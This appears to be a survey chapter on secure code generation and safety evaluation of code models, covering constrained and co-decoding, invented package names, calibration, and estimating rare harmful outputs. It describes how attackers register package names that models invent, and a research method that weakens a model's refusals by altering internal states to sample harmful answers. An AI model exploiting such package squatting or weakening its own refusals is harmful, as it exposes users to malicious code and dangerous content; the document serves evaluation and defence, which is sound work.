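*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to use constrained decoding against security flaws. It also introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts covering 34 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. Each program has to pass unit tests and a separate security check. The security check is necessary because one of the benchmark's own unit tests accepts the unsafe `send_file`.

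The main measure, *secure-pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k programs is both correct and secure. It uses the pass@k formula but counts only programs that pass both checks as successes.

Suppose a model writes 20 versions of `download`. Ten work, twelve have no known flaw, and four meet both conditions. The security rate is 60% and pass@1 is 50%, but secure-pass@1 is only 20%. The security rate includes eight programs that don't work, and it would also count an empty function as secure.

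Security rates can mislead when they don't account for whether the code works. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-tested SafeCoder, a method that fine-tunes models on secure code. CodeQL, a scanner that searches code for known flaws without running it, rated 64.8% of the programs secure, but only 3.0% were both secure and working.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, applied Fu and colleagues' method to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. In 31 cases, a working but flawed program became secure but stopped working. In about two thirds of these, the new version lacked the code that had contained the flaw. One program contained only its imports and the first line of the function.

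### Requiring and forbidding code

A security constraint specifies code that the program must or must not contain. For `download`, an evaluator could require `send_from_directory` and forbid `send_file(`. In C, a constraint might require `snprintf`, which helps prevent buffer overflows by limiting how much text it writes.

To forbid a phrase, the decoder only has to mask the token that would complete it. Requiring a phrase is harder because its place in the program isn't known in advance. Fu and colleagues tried two methods. *Constrained beam sampling* develops several unfinished programs at once. It extends some with tokens sampled from the model and others with the next piece of the required phrase, and it keeps candidates at different stages so the phrase can appear where it fits best. The other method starts from a complete draft and adjusts all its tokens together, using gradients to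 make the text more probable and closer to satisfying the constraints. It needs access to the model's parameters.

The study compared constrained decoding with SVEN, which trains a short series of vectors to put before the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. SVEN's vectors made programs more secure but less often correct. Constrained decoding scored higher on secure-pass@1 and needed no training data. With constraints, open-weight models also outperformed GPT-4.

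But people wrote the constraints by hand for each prompt, and the constrained runs could regenerate up to 100 outputs per prompt, so the comparison did not give each method equal resources. The method also adds security advice to the prompt, such as an instruction to use `snprintf`. Some of the gain may come from that advice, which customers of a closed API can also add to their prompts.

Dai and colleagues tested constraints on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and counted a program as secure only if none of three scanners found a flaw. Constraints raised secure-pass@1 for CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B but lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and StarCoder-1B. The test favoured the constraints, because Dai and colleagues chose them by scanning each model's unconstrained programs for flaws. They also corrected the indentation of the constrained programs from CodeLlama and Mistral,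 the two models that improved. On a harder set of 1,201 tasks, almost none of the four security methods they tested raised the score.

### Co-decoding with a small security model

To write a constraint, someone has to know the flaw in advance. *Co-decoding* instead uses a second, much smaller model trained on secure code. *CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained such models on 710 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. The training rewarded the small model for predicting the tokens that the fix had changed, and kept it close to the original model everywhere else.

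The two models then write the program together. At each step, the small model draws a token $v$ from its distribution $S$. If $B$ is the large model's distribution, the decoder accepts the token when

$$a < \min\left(1, \frac{B(v)}{S(v)}\right), \qquad a = 0.3$$

and otherwise draws a token from the large model. No logits change, but the effect on the output is similar to shifting them. In this invented example, each function name is a single token:

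| Next token | Large model | Small model | Ratio | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_file` | 0.65 | 0.15 | 4.3 | Yes |
| `send_from_directory` | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | Yes |

The decoder accepts whatever the small model samples, so the probability of the safe function rises from 30% to 80%. Now suppose the large model gives `send_from_directory` a probability of 0.20 and `send_file` 0.75. The ratio for the safe function falls to 0.25, so the decoder rejects it and lets the large model sample instead. The safe function then appears with probability 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, slightly below the 0.20 it would have without co-decoding. Co-decoding therefore works only where the large model already gives the safe option a reasonable probability.

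Li and colleagues report average relative gains of 5% to 37% in the share of programs that CodeQL rated secure. At temperature 0.4, the share rose from 56.0% to 66.1% for CodeGen-2.7B and from 71.7% to 74.9% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They measured correctness on a different set of tasks, HumanEval, where DeepSeek-Coder's pass@1 fell from 43.7% to 38.5%. Generation with that model took about 27% longer.

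Li and colleagues say the method suits models available only through an API. However, the API would have to reveal the probability of any token the small model proposes and let the customer continue from an edited prefix after every token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not allow this for their newest models. The two models also need the same tokenizer.

*DeepGuard* (2026) changes the logits. During training, it raises a token's score each time the token appears in secure code and lowers it each time the token appears in vulnerable code. It then adds a fixed bias based on these scores at every step of generation. This requires little extra computation, and *DeepGuard* reports a better average rate of secure and correct programs than SVEN or CoSec, though it also trains the model. A single score per token is a crude guide because it ignores context. For example, `send_file` can be unsafe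 when a user supplies the path, but `send_file("terms.pdf")` is safe.

### Tests that run the attack

Unlike a scanner, which looks for suspicious patterns, an executable security test tries the attack. For `download`, such a test would request `../config.py` and check that the server refuses. CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five languages, includes both security tests like this and ordinary tests. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used CWEval to test CoSec+, an improved version of CoSec, on six models.

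They also found a weakness in the acceptance rule. When the small model is uncertain, it gives every token a low probability, so the ratio becomes large and the decoder accepts almost anything. For example, if the small model draws a token it gave a probability of 0.001, and the large model gives that token 0.0005, the ratio is 0.5 and the decoder accepts the token. This is most likely on unfamiliar code, where the small model has learned the least about security.

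Their remedy is a gate that uses the small model only when that model is confident. One version measures confidence by the small model's highest probability, the other by its entropy. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one program was both correct and secure, at temperature 0.6.

| Model | Programs per task | Ordinary | CoSec+ | Entropy gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B | 1 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
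| StarCoder-7B | 10 | 29.6 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10 | 30.2 | 33.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 10 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 56.8 |

The evidence that co-decoding without a gate helps is weak. With ten programs per task, CoSec+ added 2.2 to 3.3 points across the six models, or three to four of the 119 tasks. At temperature 1, three models did better with it and three did worse. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder directly on the security data gave 43.0%, nearly as good as CoSec+.

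The entropy gate added 5.4 to 15.8 points at temperature 0.6, and the strongest model gained the most. However, Hu and colleagues chose the gate's threshold on a held-out part of the same benchmark, and the best setting may differ on other tasks. Even with the gate, four out of five single programs from Qwen2.5-Coder were incorrect, insecure or both. This model has 14 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's best open-weight models, which probably make fewer of these mistakes without help.

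### Invented package names

Models sometimes suggest installing packages that don't exist. For example, a model may suggest `pip install google-protobuf`, although the real package is called `protobuf`. An attacker who notices that models often suggest a certain nonexistent name can register it on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and upload malicious code. The next user or coding agent to follow the suggestion installs that code.

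An early study by Spracklen and colleagues, summarized in *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined more than a million package recommendations from 16 open and commercial models. It found that 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, and it collected 205,474 different invented names.

Liu and colleagues measured lower rates of invented packages, between 3% and 8%, in five open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, but the rate depends heavily on the prompts. CodeLlama-7B invented 6% of its packages on their main test and 26% on the tasks from the earlier study. The attack also depends on a model repeating the same invented names, and how often this happens varies by model. DeepSeek-Coder's 155 invented recommendations contained only 74 different names, while CodeLlama's 63 were all different. These figures can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models.

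Package names suit constrained decoding because the full list of valid names is available. When `pip install` appears in the output, *PackMonitor* masks every token that can't lead to one of the 706,618 names on PyPI. The rest of the answer stays unconstrained. Liu and colleagues compared this with putting real package names in the prompt and with asking the model to check its own answer. The table shows the percentage of recommended packages that did not exist.

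| Model | Ordinary | Names in the prompt | Self-check | Masking | Extra time for masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 8.4 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 13% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 0 | 8% |

Fine-tuning was less effective than masking and harmed coding performance much more. On the earlier study's tasks, it cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the model's HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. Masking left HumanEval scores unchanged, as expected, since those tasks rarely require an installation command.

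The zeros in the table mean that every name was on the list, not that every package was safe or suitable. If an attacker has registered an invented name, PyPI's list includes it. Liu and colleagues suggest refreshing the list regularly, but each refresh would also add the attackers' latest packages. A list of packages that an organization has approved would be safer, and *PackMonitor* can use one. The mask can also lead to the wrong package. A model that has written `google-` can no longer choose `protobuf`, so it has to complete another real name that starts with that prefix. Liu and colleagues tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers. Coding agents often list packages in files such as `requirements.txt`, which the current version does not monitor.

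Similar masks can block functions and parameters that a model invents for real libraries. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) found that such masks reduced these errors on one benchmark, but on two others the result depended on the model.

### What a security constraint can miss

A constraint covers only the flaws its author anticipated, and it checks the code's text, not its behaviour. If `send_file(` is forbidden, the model can write `open(os.path.join("uploads", name)).read()`, which has the same flaw. If `send_from_directory` is required, an import line or a comment containing the name satisfies the constraint. Such rules also reject some safe programs, such as one that always sends the same file.

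Someone therefore has to write constraints for each task, which is feasible for a benchmark but not for a coding assistant that can receive any request. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) makes this criticism of Fu and colleagues' method and adds that the software returns no code if the required text is missing. The paper proposes steering the model's internal states instead and reports substantially more correct programs on CodeGuard+.

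Steering can also introduce new flaws. In one task that Dai and colleagues describe, Qwen2.5-Coder had to write a program to copy a spreadsheet. The program it wrote without constraints used a data library and was safe, but the one it wrote with constraints passed the file names to a system command, so a user could hide their own command in a file name. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, co-decoding had uneven effects on flaws missing from the small model's training data. With CodeGen-2.7B, the share of secure programs rose from 37% to 76% for passwords written into the code, but fell from 70% to 48% for badly set file permissions.

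### Scanning the finished program

The main alternative is to let the model write freely, scan the result and ask for another version if the scanner finds a flaw. This works with any model, including those behind closed APIs, and the scanner can examine the whole program. In `download`, the scanner can follow the file name from the user's request to `send_file` and report a flaw only if nothing checks the name in between.

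But scanners miss many flaws. Dai and colleagues inspected about forty programs by hand and found flaws in 21. CodeQL had flagged 2 of those 21, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Llama 3.3 70B, also tested as a scanner, flagged every program, including the safe ones. The security rates that Li and colleagues report for co-decoding were measured with CodeQL alone, so they may be too high both with and without the small model.

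Feedback from a scanner can also make generated code worse. PromSec scans each program and rewrites the prompt until the scanner finds nothing. When Dai and colleagues used it with GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 60% to 46%, and secure-pass@1 fell from 37.7% to 35.6%. PromSec often removed a flaw by deleting the code around it. A retry loop therefore needs functional tests as well as a scanner. *MACGen* (2026) cites better results for prompts that ask a model to criticize and improve its own code over several turns, a method that also works through an API.

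Checking package names after generation is as reliable as masking. Before anything is installed, a short script can compare each name with the list used for masking and request a new answer if a name is not on it. This works through any API and lets the model reconsider the whole name. Liu and colleagues did not include this check in their comparison. Masking avoids a second request, which DeepSeek-Coder would have needed for about one answer in nine.

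Steering must improve on such loops by enough to justify its overhead. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) notes that protection during decoding adds overhead to every generation, while a change to the model's weights does not. Rollback has brought only small security gains so far, at most 6.4 points on the Dsec-Python benchmark in the study by Wu and colleagues. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* trains models to revise their own code as they write, partly because external scanners and repair agents are slow.

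The CWEval results give a rough idea of how much checking could help. With one program per task, the entropy gate raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 13.6% to 19.8%. Without the gate, but with ten programs per task, at least one program was correct and secure on 41.0% of tasks, and a user with tests as good as the benchmark's could have found it. That takes about ten times as many tokens, and few users have such good tests. Using the gate and generating ten programs per task gave the highest score, 56.8%. An evaluator with an open-weight model can therefore both steer and check, but should build the security tests first, because without them the evaluator can't tell whether steering has helped.

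## Using token probabilities to find doubt and rare failures

A safety researcher might use token probabilities to identify programs that are likely to be wrong before anyone runs a test, or to estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare, dangerous output. Comparing several programs works better for finding likely errors, and any API allows it. For rare failures, token probabilities can replace tens of thousands of samples, but only if the researcher can specify the failure exactly or has further access to the model.

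### Does a high probability mean correct code?

A confidence score is *calibrated* if programs with a score of 70% pass their tests 70% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator groups programs by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and pass rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If a group of 100 programs has an average confidence of 95% and 52 of them pass, the difference for that group is 43 percentage points.

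Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. Among thousands of completed lines, only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them can understate the chance that code is correct. GPT-3.5 solved 65% of HumanEval, but the product had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.63, because such products are tiny even for good programs.

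*Platt scaling* can correct such scores by fitting a curve that turns past scores into pass rates. It cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of that improvement is misleading, because even if a score contains no information, the curve gives every program the average pass rate and the ECE falls to nearly zero. Spiess and colleagues therefore also report a *skill score*, which is 0 for a forecaster who always gives the average pass rate and 1 for a perfect one. The best skill score after scaling was 0.15. The curve needed more than 64 programs with known test results, and when they applied a curve fitted to completed lines to whole functions, it did far worse than always giving the average pass rate.

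*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five later models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5) on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.015. But the AUROC was 0.58, because nearly every program got a high score, whether it worked or not.

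A score based only on the least certain position in the program did better, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 across the five models. Averaging hides a single uncertain token, which probably also explains DEER's poor results on code. On SQL, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.71.

### How training changes the scores

Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, can also make it more confident in its mistakes. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* compares base and instruction-trained versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. In both families, the trained version was more confident in programs that failed. In the base version of DeepSeek-Coder, confidence had an AUROC of 0.44, so failing programs tended to score slightly higher than passing ones. Training raised the AUROC to 0.57, so confidence became slightly better at separating passing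 programs from failing ones even though the model was more overconfident.

The effect also appears outside code. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction training raised the accuracy of six models by an average of 3.7% but also raised their ECE by 13.1%. Adding the chat template raised the ECE by another 2.7%. With open weights, an evaluator can check the template's effect by scoring the same program with and without it.

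Similarly, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training a model to reason makes it too confident in wrong answers when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Training confidence separately reduced the problem in mathematics and code without lowering accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) takes a related approach, in which the model states its confidence with each answer and the reward depends on both.

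Long reasoning also changes what the program's logprobs measure. Suppose a model decides in its reasoning to start `largest` from 0. When it then writes the line, the token `0` may have a probability of 0.99 instead of the 0.51 in the earlier example. The model might have decided differently in another attempt, but the program's logprobs no longer show that doubt.

### Many correct programs, each of them unlikely

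A correct `largest` function can call its variable `best` or `biggest`, use a loop or Python's built-in `max`, and include comments or not. Suppose a model writes a correct version 60% of the time and one buggy version 5% of the time. If the 60% is spread over hundreds of wordings with less than 1% each, ranking programs by probability puts the buggy one first, even though the model is usually right.

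*Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point that the probability of generating an answer is not the same as confidence in it. For code, a better measure adds up the probabilities of all programs $y$ that behave in the same way $b$:

$$P(b \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ behaves as } b} P(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can list all these programs, but an evaluator can generate about ten, group those that behave alike, and use the share of programs in each group. This doesn't require logprobs. Bouchard and colleagues also tried weighting each program by its token probabilities, but the weighted version never beat the best of the other methods.

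Deciding which programs behave alike is harder. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that no procedure can do this for every pair of programs, and instead compares their outputs on a set of test inputs. The inputs have to include one that exposes the bug, such as an all-negative list for `largest`. Bouchard and colleagues asked another language model whether two programs were equivalent. When they ran the Python programs, those in 96% of the groups it had judged equivalent always gave identical outputs.

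A system can also decline to answer when agreement is low. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) reports an error rate of 4.1% with GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, at a cut-off that preserved the model's usual accuracy of 36.9%. The system returned "unknown" for the remaining tasks.

### Confidence without logprobs

The table compares the methods on the 1,055 Python problems that Bouchard and colleagues used. Each range covers the five models.

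| Score | What it needs | Extra work per problem | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | Logprobs | None | 0.58–0.76 | 0.02–0.35 |
| Least certain position | Logprobs of the top candidates | None | 0.77–0.80 | 0.08–0.54 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the program is correct | Logprob of one token | One short request | 0.75–0.83 | 0.09–0.35 |
| Confidence the model states in words | Text only | One short request | 0.60–0.80 | 0.06–0.30 |
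| Agreement among 11 programs | Text only | Ten more programs and 10 to 55 comparisons | 0.83–0.86 | 0.04–0.15 |

Agreement was the most accurate method but the most expensive. Generating one program with GPT-4o cost $0.004 on average, generating ten more cost $0.036, and the comparisons added between $0.002 and $0.010. Five extra programs gave nearly the same accuracy for about half the price. No method exceeded 0.71 on Java with any model. The study did not include open-weight models or the newest closed ones, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison before relying on these figures.

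Agreement also fails to reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all eleven versions of `largest` start from 0, they agree perfectly despite sharing the bug. Running good tests is better than relying on any of these scores. Bouchard and colleagues recommend their method for when nobody can run the code.

Asking a model to state its confidence is easy but less dependable. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, none about code. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random guesser. Asking a model to re-examine its reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), this improved calibration in some reasoning models but made Claude more overconfident.

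An evaluator can use any API to measure how far to trust such answers on a particular kind of task. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), models wrote programs for 100 security-critical Python tasks and then, in a separate request, estimated the probability that their code was secure. The researchers tested the code with exploits and compared the results with these estimates.

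### How many samples a rare failure takes

Suppose a model writes a dangerous line in one program out of 10,000. If each program fails with probability $p$, then $n$ programs are all free of the failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which gives 29,956 programs, or roughly $3/p$. At the GPT-4o price above, they would cost about $120. A one-in-a-million failure would take three million programs and about $12,000, and a model that reasons at length would cost more.

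Measuring a failure rate takes many more samples than finding one failure. To estimate a rate of one in 10,000 to within 20% either way, the evaluator needs about 96 failures, which requires about 960,000 programs. If 29,956 programs contain no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, but only for the prompts and settings tested.

### Reading the probability of one string

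With logprobs, the evaluator may be able to estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. Suppose a program fetches a web page with Python's `requests` library, and the code so far ends in `requests.get(url`. If the model continues with `, verify=False`, the program no longer checks that the server is genuine, so an attacker can impersonate it. If the four tokens `,`, ` verify`, `=` and `False` have probabilities 0.50, 0.0004, 0.99 and 0.51, the probability of this continuation is their product, about 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The evaluator can get all four probabilities by appending the string to the prefix and running the model once, because a single pass gives the probabilities at every position.

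This figure covers only one way of failing. The model could also write `timeout=10, verify=False`, set `session.verify = False` two lines earlier, or use another library. The evaluator can score several such strings and add their probabilities if none is the beginning of another, but the sum is only a lower bound on the probability of failure. These probabilities also apply only once the program has reached `requests.get(url`.

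Reasoning adds another difficulty, because the probability of the string depends on the reasoning $r$ that comes before it:

$$P(\text{string} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{string} \mid x, r)$$

The evaluator has to sample many passages of reasoning, compute the string's probability after each and average the results. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains a decision to skip the check, and the string's probability is 0.9 after such a passage and one in ten million after any other. The true probability is then about 0.0009. A sample of 100 passages will contain no such decision 90% of the time, and its average will then be thousands of times too low. Customers cannot make this calculation if the API hides the reasoning.

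Truncated logprobs are a problem even when the model doesn't use reasoning. An article republished by O'Reilly criticizes Google for returning only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Such a list is nearly useless for rare events. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.002, the evaluator knows that an unlisted token such as ` verify` is below that, but not whether its probability is 0.0004 or 0.0000004.

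### Estimating failures on rare inputs

Some failures are rare because few inputs trigger them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem: how often a random input makes a model output a given token under greedy decoding. To establish the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran three small models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions, such as random Python tokens ending in a colon. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens.

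The first approach was *importance sampling*. It draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the failure more common than the original distribution $p$ does, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right]$$

If $q$ makes an input 1,000 times as common, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find input tokens that raised the target's logit, then sampled those tokens more often.

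Their other approach runs the model on random inputs instead of searching for a failing one, and records the internal state just before the logits. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of these artificial states would produce the target token. With 65,536 states, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

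Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and recombination also beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see reason to pursue methods that don't search for triggers, because some triggers may be practically impossible to find. For example, a model could misbehave only on an input with a particular cryptographic hash.

Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real user would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and returned exactly zero. Recombination overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method reaches the rare event through a series of easier steps and multiplies the steps' probabilities.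 It was less biased, but recombination scored better on a measure that penalized underestimates heavily. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

All these results concern single tokens and tiny models. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model's verdict to define an event such as "the model writes buggy code", but they did not test this.

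### Forecasting failures after release

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst case among many prompts from a much smaller set. They first measure, for each test prompt, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to them. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, the curve has the form

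$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-s}$$

with $C$ and $s$ estimated from the data. Suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is $10^{-2.7}$, and for one in 100,000 it is $10^{-1.8}$, or about 1.7%. A failure that never appeared in testing would then be fairly easy to trigger with the worst prompt.

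Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts score highest. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, which would not hold for attackers who adapt to the model.

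Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, so the same instructions worded differently did not count. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and, unlike its customers, could read Claude's logprobs. In a smaller experiment, they used only sampled text, searching 100 to 500 answers per prompt for a keyword, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. An API user could do the same, but if a prompt fails once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 100 will show no failure 99% of the time.

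In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed sentence with a judge that recognizes harmful answers in any wording. They also used importance sampling, but on the model's outputs. They changed the model's internal states to weaken its refusals, sampled answers from this altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely it was under the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure probability near one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

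Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling could confirm the second figure, but the first is too small to confirm that way.

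Angell and colleagues did not test code or reasoning models. For code, an evaluator could give the same open-weight model a system prompt that asks for quick, careless programs, then run exploit tests on the results. The evaluator would weight each program that fails by its probability under the ordinary prompt divided by its probability under the careless one. This needs the logprobs of complete programs under both prompts, but no access to internal states. A few programs may dominate the estimate, as with the weights that correct for masking, so the evaluator should check the method against plain sampling on a more common flaw.

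### Which safety questions need logits

An API user can measure common behaviour without token probabilities, by generating programs and checking how often the model writes insecure code, refuses a request or invents a package. This is practical for rates down to about one in 1,000, which take 2,995 programs to detect and cost about $12 at the GPT-4o price. Repeated sampling also accounts for the hidden reasoning, since the model reasons afresh each time.

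Evaluators need logits when a probability is too small to estimate by sampling, or when they want to know whether a small probability has changed. Suppose that further training raises the chance of `, verify=False` after a given prefix from one in a million to one in 100,000. An evaluator with logprobs can see this by scoring the string once with each model. With samples alone, the evaluator would need about 300,000 programs to have a good chance of seeing the failure even once in the newer model. The same applies to comparing prompts, or to checking whether a safety fix has removed a behaviour or only made it rarer.

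Several methods need the weights as well, including those of Wu and Hilton and of Angell and colleagues. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal state before the model writes its first token and predicts whether the model's programs will disagree with each other. Once trained, the classifier could give a warning without the need to generate several programs.

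For a coding agent, logits cover only part of the risk. Whether the agent deletes the wrong directory also depends on the files it finds and the error messages it receives, so the evaluator has to simulate those and average over them. Every method here also needs a string, a test or a judge to detect the failure.

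## Choosing between open weights and a closed API

An evaluator who wants to know how often GPT-6 Astra writes insecure code has to use OpenAI's API. The newest closed models can't be used to test whether rollback repairs faulty programs, because that test requires a model that accepts an edited prefix. Many projects study code models in general, and either kind of access would give them some evidence.

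Downloaded weights stay the same for as long as the evaluator keeps the files. With them, researchers can fully control decoding and read the model's internal states, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later. An API gives evaluators access to stronger models without any hardware of their own. Testing through an API also covers the product customers use, including the vendor's safety classifiers and serving software.

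Confidentiality alone can decide the choice. According to Wu, Wang and Fan, electricity companies typically need to run models on their own premises because of secrecy, regulation, reproducibility and cost. Anthropic keeps data from Claude Fable 5.1 for 30 days unless it has expressly authorized an exception. An evaluator with a secret test set or a client's source code may have to accept a weaker model on a private machine.

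### How far behind the best open-weight models are

On coding alone, the gap between open-weight and closed models nearly closed in October 2026. In its announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, its highest score on the test at the time, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap is probably wider now.

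Other estimates express the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for a general capability index, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) for the length of task a model can complete, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) for cybersecurity.

| What the estimate covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
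|---|---|---|
| General capability, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General capability, best US open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counted only publicly available models, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

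Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, a research organization that measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, in hours of human work. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models' lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$ times as long. Mozilla finds that either kind of model is adequate for tasks shorter than about eight hours. A programmer can write a function like `largest` in a minute, so using the stronger model matters less for a study of short programs than for a study of agents that work all day.

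The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading models has changed quickly. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it was three points behind first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. By December 4, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models explain some of the change, but the index's tests also change between versions, so the two figures may not be on the same scale.

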